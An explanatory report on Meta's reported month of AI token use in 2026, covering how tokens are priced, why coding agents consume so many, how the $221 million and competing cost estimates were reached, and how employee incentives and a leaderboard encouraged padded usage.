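# Meta's $221 million month of AI tokens and the move to token budgets

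## What was reported, and how companies pay for AI tokens

Companies that give their staff AI models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT increasingly pay by the token, a small unit of text that the model processes. Early in 2026, several large technology firms urged employees to use these tools as much as they could. By the summer, token budgets had become normal, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was one of the best-known heavy spenders.

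The $221 million figure comes from the headline of IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*, published in early July 2026. The article's text never mentions the figure or how anyone reached it. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) had already reported the token count behind the story in April. It relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that Meta's employees had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That total came from Claudeonomics, a dashboard one employee made to rank the company's 250 heaviest users and took down two days after the news broke. In June Meta changed course, telling about 6,000 employees in a memo that internal AI use was on track to cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that it would manage tokens through budgets from 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from tokenmaxxing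 to token managing*.

### What a token is

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the example "tiktoken is great!", which one of the company's tokenizers splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the same token as the word after it. A newer tokenizer also produces six tokens, but it splits "tiktoken" into "t", "ikt" and "oken".

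Different tokenizers also often produce different totals for the same text. "2 + 2 = 4" comes to five tokens under one and seven under another, and a Japanese birthday greeting that took 14 tokens under OpenAI's oldest scheme takes 8 under a newer one. So a company that adds up tokens across several models is adding slightly different units. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in ordinary English.

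By that rule, 60 trillion tokens is about 45 trillion words. The dashboard covered roughly 85,000 employees, so the average for the month was about 700 million tokens each, or more than 500 million words. Much of the text was presumably code, for which the rule is less accurate. Nobody types or reads that much in a month, but what providers count helps explain how the total can be so high.

### Input, output and cached tokens

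Input tokens are those the model reads, including the user's question, any attached files and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are those it writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. OpenAI bills for that reasoning as output even though it doesn't appear in the answer, so a short reply can cost much more than its length suggests. Cached tokens are input that the provider has kept from an earlier request and can reuse at a discount.

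The table gives list prices from late 2026, in dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and from OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |

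The charge for a request is the number of tokens in each category multiplied by that category's price per million tokens, added together and divided by a million.

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all four models, and eight times as much on the older GPT-5.3. The price lists don't explain the gap. The usual engineering explanation is that a model can process all the tokens in a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the whole network for each. An output token therefore occupies an expensive chip for longer than an input token does.

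Providers discount cached input because they can skip work they have already done. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding tool, the system compares the beginning of each new request with content it processed recently, and the match must be exact. If anything in the beginning changes, the system has to recompute everything after the change. A program that put the current time at the top of every request, for instance, would lose nearly the whole benefit. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour, so five-minute storage pays for itself the first time the model rereads the text. OpenAI does not charge for storing text in Codex, its coding agent.

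The cheapest type of token on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20 cents per million and the most expensive costs $20, a hundredfold difference. A total such as Meta's 60 trillion tokens therefore gives only a rough idea of the bill without a breakdown by type.

### Why an agent uses so many more tokens than a chat

A language model retains no information between requests, so when a user asks a chatbot a second question, the software sends the first question and its answer again along with it. This hardly matters in a chat. If each question is 30 tokens long and each answer is 400, the model reads about 20,000 tokens and writes 4,000 over ten exchanges.

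An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, each of which is a new request to the model. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The software sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use, notes on the project and the programmer's message. The model replies with a short command to open a file. The software runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. The model then replies with a command to run the test, and the software adds the error messages and sends the whole transcript a third time. This material is called the context, and the software resends all of it at each step until the task is done.

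An agent's context fills up quickly. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, a long page of technical documentation 25,000, and a research paper in PDF form 125,000. Describing Anthropic's browser tools to the model takes about 6,600 tokens before the agent opens a page.

If a task takes 100 steps and, for simplicity, the context stays at 50,000 tokens throughout, the model reads 50,000 × 100 = 5 million input tokens. If it writes 200 tokens at each step, it writes 20,000 in total, or about 15,000 words. The task uses roughly 200 times as many tokens as the ten-question chat, and more than 98% of them are text the model is rereading.

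In practice the context grows, because each command and its result join the transcript. With a starting context of *C* tokens, *a* tokens added per step and *n* steps, the total input is

*nC* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term rises with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 500 tokens, the 100-step task takes about 7.5 million input tokens, and a 200-step task takes nearly 20 million, more than two and a half times as many.

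Caching can lower the cost of this task without changing its token count. At the Opus 5.5 prices, 5 million uncached input tokens cost $20. If the software instead stores the 50,000 tokens once, for 25 cents, and the model rereads them from the cache 99 times, for 99 cents, the input costs $1.24. The output adds 40 cents either way, so the task costs $20.40 without caching and $1.64 with it. The lower figure assumes that each step follows before the stored copy expires.

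The count grows further when agents run for hours unattended or start other agents, each with its own context. OpenAI notes that the "Ultra" setting for its Codex and Work products may run additional agents, whose tokens go on the same bill. If an agent hands parts of a job to five helpers, all working on the scale of the example, the total comes to 30 million tokens.

By this measure, Meta's average of some 700 million tokens per employee looks much less strange. It equals about 140 runs of 5 million tokens in a month, or fewer than five a day. But Munis gives the leading user's consumption as 281 billion tokens, which would be one such run every 46 seconds for 30 days. One person could reach that only with many agents working at once, or with far larger contexts. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token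 consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

### Paying by the seat and by the token

A company can buy AI tools by the seat or by the token. A seat costs a fixed fee per person per month and usually includes some allowance of use. Under per-token billing, the provider meters the tokens everyone uses and charges for them at the rates above. Many business plans charge a seat fee for access and a metered fee on top.

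Per-seat pricing became hard to sustain once agents arrived. When GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, changed the pricing of its coding assistant, Copilot, it wrote that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. It said it had been covering much of the difference itself. On 1 June 2026 it replaced its old billing unit, the "premium request", with credits, which are used up according to the input, output and cached tokens each user consumes. Seat prices did not change. An enterprise seat still costs $39 a month and now includes $39 of credits, though GitHub added a temporary bonus for existing customers over the summer. At the Opus 5.5 prices, $39 pays for about two dozen of the 100-step runs described above, if the caching works.

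Anthropic went further with its large customers. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported in April that the company was replacing its Standard and Premium enterprise seats with seats at $10 and $20 a month that covered only access, and was asking customers to commit to a minimum monthly spend. Anthropic has since merged the two new seats into one. According to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee still includes no usage, and the company bills every token at its standard rates. Customers on the old seats, whose fee includes a usage allowance, move to the new system when they next renew.

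OpenAI's move to token pricing has been patchier. Under a version of its *ChatGPT Rate Card* from after August 2025, business customers paid 10 credits per message for GPT-5 Thinking and 50 for GPT-5 Pro, regardless of length. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) introduced seats for the company's coding agent, Codex, that had no fixed fee and were billed entirely by token use. OpenAI stopped offering new seats of this kind on its Business plan in June. Enterprise customers on token-based contracts now pay in dollars per token for both chat and coding. Those on older credit contracts still pay a flat 10 credits per chat message to GPT-6, but pay token rates for Codex.

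Smaller customers can still buy by the seat. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes Business seats that come with their own usage limits, beyond which a firm may buy credits. OpenAI has also added a more expensive Premium seat, which *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists at $100 a month on annual billing, with five times the usage of a standard seat. The providers' own terms therefore confirm a shift to per-token billing for large enterprises and for agents, mostly in 2026, but not a general end to the flat fee.

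The change moves the risk of heavy use from the provider to the customer. Under a flat fee, an employee who leaves an agent running overnight uses up an allowance, and the provider bears any loss. When the provider meters tokens, the employer pays for every step the agent takes. Anthropic's smaller enterprise customers buy shared credits in advance, so one heavy user can exhaust the balance and stop work for everybody. Customers who negotiate contracts through Anthropic's sales staff get an invoice at the end of the month. Unless the company has set a limit, one person's heavy use increases that invoice without stopping anyone else's work.

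### The tools Meta's staff used

The name Claudeonomics and Meta's later decisions both suggest that Anthropic's Claude was the main tool. *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the June memo set out a plan to steer employees away from outside coding tools, especially Claude, and towards MetaCode, Meta's in-house coding assistant, formerly called Devmate. Staff would keep their access to outside models. One of the dashboard's joke titles was "Model Connoisseur", which suggests that people were switching among several models, but neither Munis nor 张 breaks down the 60 trillion tokens by model.

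The missing split makes Meta's actual cost harder to estimate. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, so a customer of Meta's size may well pay less than the list price even for Claude. And if the dashboard also counted tokens from Meta's own models running on its own machines, Meta paid for the chips and electricity to produce those tokens rather than buying them from a supplier.

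## Checking the $221 million figure

No calculation behind IBTimes UK's $221 million figure has turned up, but readers can check it against the public token count and Anthropic's list prices. At those prices, that month's use could have cost from about $40 million to more than $400 million, depending mostly on how much of the text the models reread from a cache.

### The trail back to the dashboard

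IBTimes UK based its article on research by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), the report on that research, describes conversations with more than 50 companies about their token spending. It puts Meta's use at over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and IBTimes UK repeats that count. The $221 million figure does not appear in the free part of the report. The rest, open only to subscribers, summarizes selected conversations with companies. The figure may come from there, or IBTimes UK may have calculated it for the headline.

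The token count comes from The Information, which obtained a copy of the Claudeonomics dashboard. The copy showed 60.2 trillion tokens over 30 days, and the count later rose to 73.7 trillion before the dashboard closed. On 12 June 2026, The Information published a later story by Jyoti Mann about Meta's plan to limit employees' AI use. *AI*, Parekh's newsletter post on the plan, quotes that story at length.

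The $221 million figure appears to come from the higher count, since 73.7 trillion tokens at $3 per million would cost $221.1 million. Anthropic's list price for input to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its mid-range model, was $3 per million tokens. With the lower count of 60.2 trillion tokens, reaching $221 million would require a price of $3.67 per million, which does not appear on Anthropic's price list.

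No source confirms this reconstruction. The text of the IBTimes UK article gives only the 60 trillion count, so whoever wrote the headline would have had to find 73.7 trillion somewhere else. Other calculations also produce $3 per million tokens. Anthropic halves its prices for batch work, which customers submit in bulk and collect later. For Claude Opus 4.6, its top general model at the time, that means $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. If 95% of the tokens are input and 5% are output, the average is again exactly $3.00.

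If somebody multiplied the whole token count by Sonnet's input price, they treated every token as new text that a mid-range model read once. Ignoring the discount on cached tokens raises the estimate, while ignoring the higher price of output and any use of the more expensive Opus lowers it.

### Which month the count covers

Published accounts disagree about which month it was. Huang and colleagues write that Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February. IBTimes UK's *Meta Engineer Burned $500K a Month on AI Tokens* cites a user of the social network X who says the ranking began in March. The $221 million headline ran in July, so a reader could easily assume the month was June.

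Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026) appeared on 7 April, the day after The Information's first story about the ranking, and describes the 60 trillion tokens as the total for the past 30 days. If the copy of the dashboard was current, that period ran from about 7 March to 5 April 2026, so the month was mostly March. Huang and colleagues may have had other data for February, but they don't name any.

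The 73.7 trillion count is harder to date. In *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*, a June article on the same Chinese site, 卜 describes it as the 30-day number after a further rise, but the passage Parekh quotes gives no period for it.

At 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, Meta's staff were using about 2 trillion a day. For a rolling 30-day total to rise by 13.5 trillion in the two days between the first story and the dashboard's closure, staff would have had to use nearly 9 trillion a day, more than four times their usual rate. Either the copy was already some days old when the story ran, or use surged, or the higher number was a running total that never dropped its oldest days. A running total would take about a week to grow by 13.5 trillion at the usual rate, and would then cover about 37 days.

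Any estimate depends more on the assumed price per token than on which of the two token counts is used. Using 60.2 trillion tokens instead of 73.7 trillion lowers the estimate by 18%, while the choice of price can change it tenfold.

### From tokens to dollars

The rule for pricing a single request extends to a company's whole bill, summed over every model and token type, less any discount:

cost = Σ (tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × list price per million × (1 − discount)

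The blended price is the average price per million tokens, calculated by dividing the total cost by the number of tokens in millions. A trillion is a million millions, so at a blended price of $1, a trillion tokens cost $1 million and 73.7 trillion tokens cost $73.7 million.

Opus 4.6 is a reasonable model to price first because the press based its estimates on it and it was the newest Opus that month. Its successor came out on 16 April, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026). Per million tokens, Anthropic lists Opus 4.6 at $5 for fresh input, $25 for output, $0.50 for reading cached text and $6.25 for storing text in the cache for five minutes.

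At these prices, the 73.7 trillion tokens would have cost $37 million if all of them had been cached reads and $1.84 billion if all had been output. An estimate outside that range must assume a different model or a special rate, or contain a mistake.

Getting a figure inside the range requires assuming a mix of token types. Suppose 90% of the tokens were cached reads and the rest split as follows.

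| Token type | Share of tokens | Price per million | Contribution to blended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached reads | 90% | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| Cache writes | 5% | $6.25 | $0.31 |
| Fresh input | 4% | $5.00 | $0.20 |
| Output | 1% | $25.00 | $0.25 |
| Total | 100% | | $1.21 |

At that blended price, 73.7 trillion tokens cost about $89 million. Output tokens make up 1% of the total in this calculation but account for a fifth of the cost.

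If nothing was cached, and 95% of the tokens were input and 5% were output, the blended price would be 0.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $25 = $6.00, and the month would cost $442 million. Some of the difference from the cached estimate comes from the larger share of output. With output held at 1%, the uncached month would still cost $383 million, more than four times the cached one.

### Token mixes from real coding agents

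Several groups have measured the mix in daily use, so the shares don't have to be guessed. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers over roughly eight months, covering about 4,300 working sessions with Claude Code and Codex. Both tools record each session by default, including the tokens each model call used, and the researchers converted the two log formats into one.

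In the Claude data, 95.5% of tokens were cached reads, 4.2% were input processed afresh, and 0.3% were output. The researchers used the providers' published rates to price these 28.6 billion tokens at about $22,700, or $0.79 per million, for a mix of mainly Opus models. The Codex data comes to $0.67 per million.

SyFI, the researchers' laboratory at the University of Washington, has since published a larger version that runs to late July 2026. Its Claude sessions contain 65.8 billion cached reads, 3.3 billion newly processed input tokens and 257 million output tokens. The newly processed tokens include both fresh input and cache writes, which the published totals don't separate. At Opus 4.6 prices, Meta's month would cost $59 million if they were all fresh input, $64 million if they were all cache writes at the five-minute storage price (a blended $0.86 per million tokens), and $77 million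 if they were all cache writes at the one-hour price.

*State of AI coding spend* uses separate data and gives almost the same result. It covers $2.3 million of usage by 800 developers and reports that 94.8% of tokens were cache reads, 4.2% cache writes, 0.8% other input and 0.2% output. At Opus 4.6 prices, that mix costs $0.83 per million tokens, or $61 million for 73.7 trillion.

Peng and colleagues at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, found an even lower price. They followed one developer using Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which have the same list prices as Opus 4.6. Over 28 days, 99.3% of the input came from the cache, which cut the cost by 88.6%, to an average of $0.57 per million tokens. At that price, Meta's tokens for the month would cost $42 million, but one developer on one project is weak evidence for a company of 85,000 people.

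The measured mixes also show that the uncached case's 5% output share is too high. Vaughan (2026), in *87% Agent, 13% Human*, reports that across 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, the median model call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and a reply of 247, or about 275 input tokens per output token. The ratio in the Zhu data is 294. At SyFI's measured output share of 0.37%, the uncached month on Opus 4.6 would cost $374 million.

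| Mix, at Opus 4.6 list prices unless noted | Cached reads | Output | Blended price | 60.2 trillion tokens | 73.7 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (one developer, Opus 4.7 and 4.8) | 99.3% of input | not given | $0.57 | $34 million | $42 million |
| Zhu and colleagues (Claude, models as used) | 95.5% | 0.3% | $0.79 | $48 million | $59 million |
| *State of AI coding spend* | 94.8% | 0.2% | $0.83 | $50 million | $61 million |
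| SyFI (Claude, five-minute storage) | 94.9% | 0.4% | $0.86 | $52 million | $64 million |
| Assumed mix with caching | 90% | 1% | $1.21 | $73 million | $89 million |
| No caching, measured output | 0% | 0.4% | $5.07 | $305 million | $374 million |
| No caching, assumed output | 0% | 5% | $6.00 | $361 million | $442 million |

If Meta's staff used Opus 4.6 in roughly the way these developers used their tools, the list price of the month's tokens was around $60 million, and the $221 million headline figure is about three and a half times too high. For that figure to be right at Opus prices, only about half of the input could have come from the cache (46% if the rest was fresh input, 58% if it was cache writes).

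A cached share that low is possible. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on the same job, using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, through the same cloud service. The service read 92 to 98% of the input from its cache when the agent was Codex or a small open tool called pi. With Claude Code it read only 2 to 11%, and the job cost $1.86 per run, compared with $0.08 through pi. The study attributes about a ninefold difference in cost to the cache and the rest of the gap to Claude Code's larger volume of tokens. It did not establish why the cache failed. The result is weak evidence about Claude Code with Anthropic's own models, for which the other measurements found cached shares of 95% or more. But a company that puts its own software between the agent and the model, as large firms often do, could break the cache without noticing.

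Working habits also affect how much of the input comes from the cache. In SyFI's Claude data, 98.1% of the input came from the cache when a step followed a tool's result, but only 82.8% did when it followed a message from the user. People stop to read, think or go to lunch, and the stored copy expires. In the earlier version of the data, Zhu and colleagues found that only 19% of the newly processed input was new text. The system had already processed the other 81% and had to process it again.

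An agent running unattended has few of these pauses, so the tokens some Meta employees used to climb the ranking may have cost less per million than those their colleagues used for ordinary work.

The comparison may be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues recorded their own research group and say that its projects and habits may bias the data. The 800 developers in *State of AI coding spend* submitted their own usage, and most used these tools nearly every day. Meta's count included employees in other kinds of jobs, whose chats and documents may have a quite different token mix. Each percentage point of input that moves from cached reads to cache writes adds about $4.2 million to the cost of 73.7 trillion Opus tokens. If the cached share were 90% instead of the 95% SyFI found, the estimate would rise from $64 million to about $86 million.

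### The competing estimates

Most other writers who priced the same month multiplied the 60 trillion tokens by a single price. Munis priced only the leading user's 281 billion tokens, which came to more than $1.4 million at $5 per million, the input price of Opus 4.6. Mikina, a commenter on a programming forum, applied the same price to the whole company and got about $300 million a month. This assumes that Meta had no caching and that the models produced no output. Because real agents produce so little output, the result is close to the $305 million estimate for 60.2 trillion tokens, which also assumes no caching but includes the measured output.

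Wallstreetcn arrived at $900 million by using an average price of $15 per million tokens for Opus 4.6, the midpoint between the $5 input price and the $25 output price. That average is right only if the models wrote as many tokens as they read, which would mean 30 trillion output tokens in a month. In the measured sessions, output was less than 0.5% of all tokens. Wallstreetcn did warn that nobody outside Meta knew which models the company used or what it paid for them.

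Gergely repeats the $900 million figure in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, as the cost at Anthropic's standard prices. He adds that Meta probably bought at a discount, which could still leave a bill of $100 million or more. A discount alone would have to be 89% to bring $900 million down to $100 million, and he offers no evidence of such a deal. Caching would account for most of the gap even without a discount, so $100 million may still be roughly right.

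A much larger estimate comes from Mensah (2026), in *Meta's 'Claudeonomics'*, who puts the cost at about $9 billion at public prices.

| Estimate for the month | Token count | Implied price per million | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely: $100 million or more | 60.2 trillion | $1.66 or more | a supposed discount on $900 million |
| IBTimes UK: $221 million | 73.7 trillion, if the reconstruction is right | $3.00 | unexplained |
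| Mikina: about $300 million | 60 trillion | $5.00 | Opus 4.6 input |
| Wallstreetcn: about $900 million | 60 trillion | $15.00 | midpoint of Opus 4.6 input and output |
| Mensah: about $9 billion | 60 trillion | $150.00 | unexplained |

None of these estimates uses a measured mix of token types, which is the main reason they differ from one another and from the roughly $60 million that the coding-agent data suggest.

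### Catching errors of unit and price

Dividing the dollars by the tokens exposes most mistakes. Mensah's $9 billion for 60 trillion tokens implies $150 per million, six times the output price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic does list that price for output from Opus 4.6 in fast mode, a premium setting that produces answers more quickly, but Meta would have had to generate all 60 trillion tokens as output in that mode. It is far more likely that the $9 billion is a tenfold error for the $900 million that Wallstreetcn had published the day before. Mensah also writes that Meta processed these tokens on its own infrastructure, which doesn't fit the reports that its engineers relied heavily on Claude.

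The leading user's total has been misreported in the same way. Mensah writes that this person averaged 281 billion tokens a day, then says in the same sentence that this is 9.36 billion a day for a month. Only the second number can be the daily one, because 9.36 billion times 30 is about 281 billion. At 281 billion a day, one person would have used 8.4 trillion tokens in the month, or 14% of the company's total. The confusion may have started with Munis and Wallstreetcn, who both described 281 billion as the user's average over the period. BestHub's *Meta’s Tokenmaxxing Craze* divides 281 billion by 30 and gets 93.7 billion, which is ten times too high.

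IBTimes UK repeats a claim posted on X that one Meta engineer spent roughly $500,000 in a month on roughly 300 million tokens. That is $1,667 per million tokens, 11 times the highest price on Anthropic's list. If the count was really 300 billion, the price falls to $1.67 per million, which is believable for an agent with decent caching. That count would also be close to the 281 billion tokens used by the dashboard's top user, so the post may describe the same person. Nobody has confirmed the $500,000 either. At SyFI's mix and Opus 4.6 prices, 281 billion tokens would cost about $243,000.

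Using prices from the wrong date also distorts the estimate. AI Productivity lists Opus 4.6 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Those were the rates for Opus 4 and 4.1, and they triple any estimate for Opus 4.6. Prices that are too recent make the estimate too low. At Anthropic's late-2026 prices for Opus 5.5, SyFI's mix costs about $0.50 per million tokens, so 73.7 trillion tokens would cost only $37 million. Meta paid for its tokens in the spring, when cached reads on the top Opus model cost two and a half times as much.

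Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 and later models use a new tokenizer that may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. Someone comparing Meta's March total with one from the summer could mistake some of these extra tokens for growth in use.

A token count can fall while the bill rises. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tools' output raised the billed cost by 6.8%. The agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

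### SemiAnalysis's estimates and Anthropic's revenue

Huang and colleagues put Meta's spending at close to $50,000 or more per employee per year, at list price. They also estimate that Meta was "only a 3-5% customer for Anthropic", which presumably means it accounted for 3 to 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

At $50,000 a year each, 85,000 employees would cost $4.25 billion a year, or $354 million a month. Huang and colleagues don't show how they reached $50,000, but 70 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million, multiplied by 12 and divided by 85,000 people, is about $49,400. They too appear to have charged every token at the Opus input price and left out the caching discount.

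The revenue estimate gives a much smaller sum. BestHub's *Why Meta Employees Are Burning 60 Trillion AI Tokens* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue from Claude at more than $30 billion in 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year, so this equals $2.5 billion a month. Three to five percent of that is $75 million to $125 million, which over 70 trillion tokens would be a blended price of $1.07 to $1.79 per million tokens. BestHub is a weak source, since it made a tenfold error about the leading user. Its revenue figure seems to date from the weeks when the ranking was in the news.

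The two SemiAnalysis figures therefore differ by a factor of three to five. Anthropic's revenue had probably grown by 30 June, when the report came out, and each additional $10 billion a year adds $25 million a month to the lower end of the range and $42 million to the upper. But Anthropic would have needed $85 billion in annualized revenue for $354 million a month to be 5% of it. Caching is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Negotiated discounts would further widen the gap between the list price and what Meta paid Anthropic, as would any tokens Meta bought from other companies or produced itself.

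The revenue check also rules out the largest estimates. Spending $9 billion a month would come to $108 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's total revenue at the time. Even at $900 million a month, Meta's employees would have accounted for over a third of Anthropic's sales.

Huang and colleagues cite data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, on its customers' AI spending. The median customer spends $136 a year per employee, a customer at the 90th percentile about $7,300, and one at the 99th almost $90,000. For Meta, an estimate of $64 million a month is about $9,000 a year per employee, while $221 million a month is about $31,000. Both figures are high but possible for a company that had told its staff AI use would count in their reviews. Huang and colleagues also quote Anthropic's documentation, which says Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250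 a month per developer. At $64 million, Meta's average would be about $750 a month across all employees, not just programmers.

Later evidence points to higher spending. In its June memo, Meta expected internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026, while a steady $64 million a month would come to less than $0.8 billion. The Next Web's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models* reports that Meta was still paying Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a month that summer, after some cutbacks. Both figures could still be consistent with $64 million in March, since the payments may cover more than the use the dashboard counted and the memo described an exponential rise. But they make it harder to apply the estimate beyond March, and they leave open the possibility that Meta's tokens cost more than those in the published samples.

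### What outsiders don't know

The largest gap in the data is the share of tokens that were cached. The dashboard awarded a "Cache Wizard" title, which suggests that it had some data on caching, but no report gives the breakdown. The 73.7 trillion count almost certainly includes cached reads. If it left them out, the true volume would be around 20 times larger and, on SyFI's mix, the month would cost about $1.2 billion at Opus 4.6 prices, which is half of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the April rate.

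The estimate also depends on which Claude model people used. Sonnet 4.6 costs three-fifths as much as Opus 4.6 for every type of token, and Haiku 4.5, the cheapest current Claude model that spring, costs one-fifth as much. The $64 million estimate would fall to $38 million if everyone had used Sonnet and $13 million if everyone had used Haiku. Fast mode multiplies every Opus 4.6 price by six. If half of the tokens had gone through it, the month would have cost about $223 million, which is also close to the headline figure.

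Outsiders also don't know Meta's discount, though a 30% discount would lower any of the Claude estimates by 30%. Meta may also have moved to a different arrangement. SemiAnalysis believes that Meta was in final talks with Anthropic for private instances of Claude, similar to the access that large cloud providers offer, and such a deal could have its own prices.

Finally, outside companies may not have billed Meta for all the tokens. According to Wallstreetcn, Meta's employees used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as internal tools, including MyClaw, Meta's version of the OpenClaw agent, and Manus, an agent company Meta had recently bought. According to The Information's June story, as Parekh quotes it, staff also had access to models Meta developed itself. None of the accounts makes clear whether the dashboard counted those models. If they supplied a quarter of the 73.7 trillion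 tokens, outside companies billed Meta for about 55 trillion, which would cost $48 million at SyFI's mix and Opus 4.6 prices. That excludes Meta's own cost of producing the other 18 trillion.

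## Finding what drove the consumption

A high token count can come from people who had more work for AI to do or wanted a higher count, or from a fault such as an agent stuck in a loop. The total alone doesn't show which. Meta employees have described colleagues padding their numbers, and the company had given staff reasons to do it. But no source measures what share of Meta's tokens was wasted, and use kept growing after the Claudeonomics ranking disappeared.

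### What Meta rewarded

In November 2025, according to 卜, Meta told employees that showing "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and that the company would reward the best performers. Munis attributes the message to Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer.

Larger bonuses followed in January. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) describes a new review system, Checkpoint, with four ratings. Meta expected to rate about 20% of staff "Outstanding", for 200% of their base bonus, and 70% "Excellent", for 115%. Another 7% would get at most half, and the last 3% nothing. A few top performers could get 300%. Moving from "Excellent" to "Outstanding" would raise a person's bonus by nearly three-quarters. Checkpoint was due to start in mid-2026, according to Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026),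 but it applied to that year's performance, so staff already had reason to think about it in March.

Meta presented Checkpoint as a reward for output, and Angelo's account of it doesn't mention tokens. But HR Grapevine's *'Impact-evidence'* (2026) reports that at an all-company meeting in January, leaders tied ratings and bonuses to evidence of AI-driven output. An employee now had to show both that the work was good and that AI had contributed to it, and a token count is much easier to produce than proof of good work.

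Some of Meta's targets were for AI use itself. Meta wanted 65% of engineers to write more than three-quarters of their committed code with AI by the first half of the year, according to daily.dev's *Meta implements further layoffs*. 龙 reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* that token use was one of the hundreds of measures Meta's performance system tracked.

How much those measures counted is in dispute. Twenty-six employees whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company in July 2026. They allege that it used token dashboards, among other data, to choose the 8,000 people it was cutting (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*). They argue that people on medical or parental leave could not build up scores on these dashboards. They also say that internal dashboards sorted staff into "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled",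 according to *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*. Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company never used the labels to evaluate performance. That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's report that Meta's September review guidance removed references to "usage of AI" and to the "AI Native" designation. If the labels had no role in reviews, Meta had no reason to mention them in the earlier guidance. The complaint's claim about layoffs remains an allegation. But what staff believed in the spring matters as much for explaining the token count as how managers actually used the data.

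### How the ranking worked and how it ended

Claudeonomics used data Meta already collected, and its top titles were "Session Immortal" and "Token Legend", according to The Information. Meta also had a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers, so removing Claudeonomics did not stop the company from counting tokens.

Besides leaving agents running for hours, some employees ran several at once to raise their token counts, according to 卜. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* that others told agents to make meaningless changes to code or set up transcription bots. Meta engineers told Gergely that many colleagues ran an internal agent similar to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and got little or nothing from it. They also said that anyone who read the top-ranked employees' prompts in Meta's internal logs could see that they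 were producing throwaway work.

One long-serving engineer gave Gergely a different explanation. The engineer thought the ranking's unspoken purpose was to generate training data for Meta's own coding model, since more AI use produces more records of programmers working with agents. Nothing else supports this theory, and the ranking was an employee's side project, which would be an odd way to carry out such a plan. Records of agents doing pointless work would also make poor training data.

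Accounts conflict on who took the ranking down. Meta told Munis that the employee who built it removed it "at their discretion" and that the company had not asked for this. WIRED also says the employee removed it. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media, and *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (Tan, 2026) also says Meta took it down. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, attributes the removal to concern about rewarding consumption instead of results. An early version of Munis's article, which survives as QOSHE's *Meta just killed a dashboard that let employees compete* (2026), attributed the removal to Meta in its headline.

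None of the accounts that say Meta closed the ranking names anyone who gave the order. The notice on the page said "we've made the decision" and gave the leak of its data as the reason, without mentioning waste. That fits Meta's statement better than those accounts, though an employee whose project had just embarrassed the company may have felt pressure to close it without being told to. If Meta closed the ranking because of padding, its managers had recognized the problem by early April, but a closure by the employee over the leak would not be evidence of how much padding there was.

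### Why token counts fail as targets

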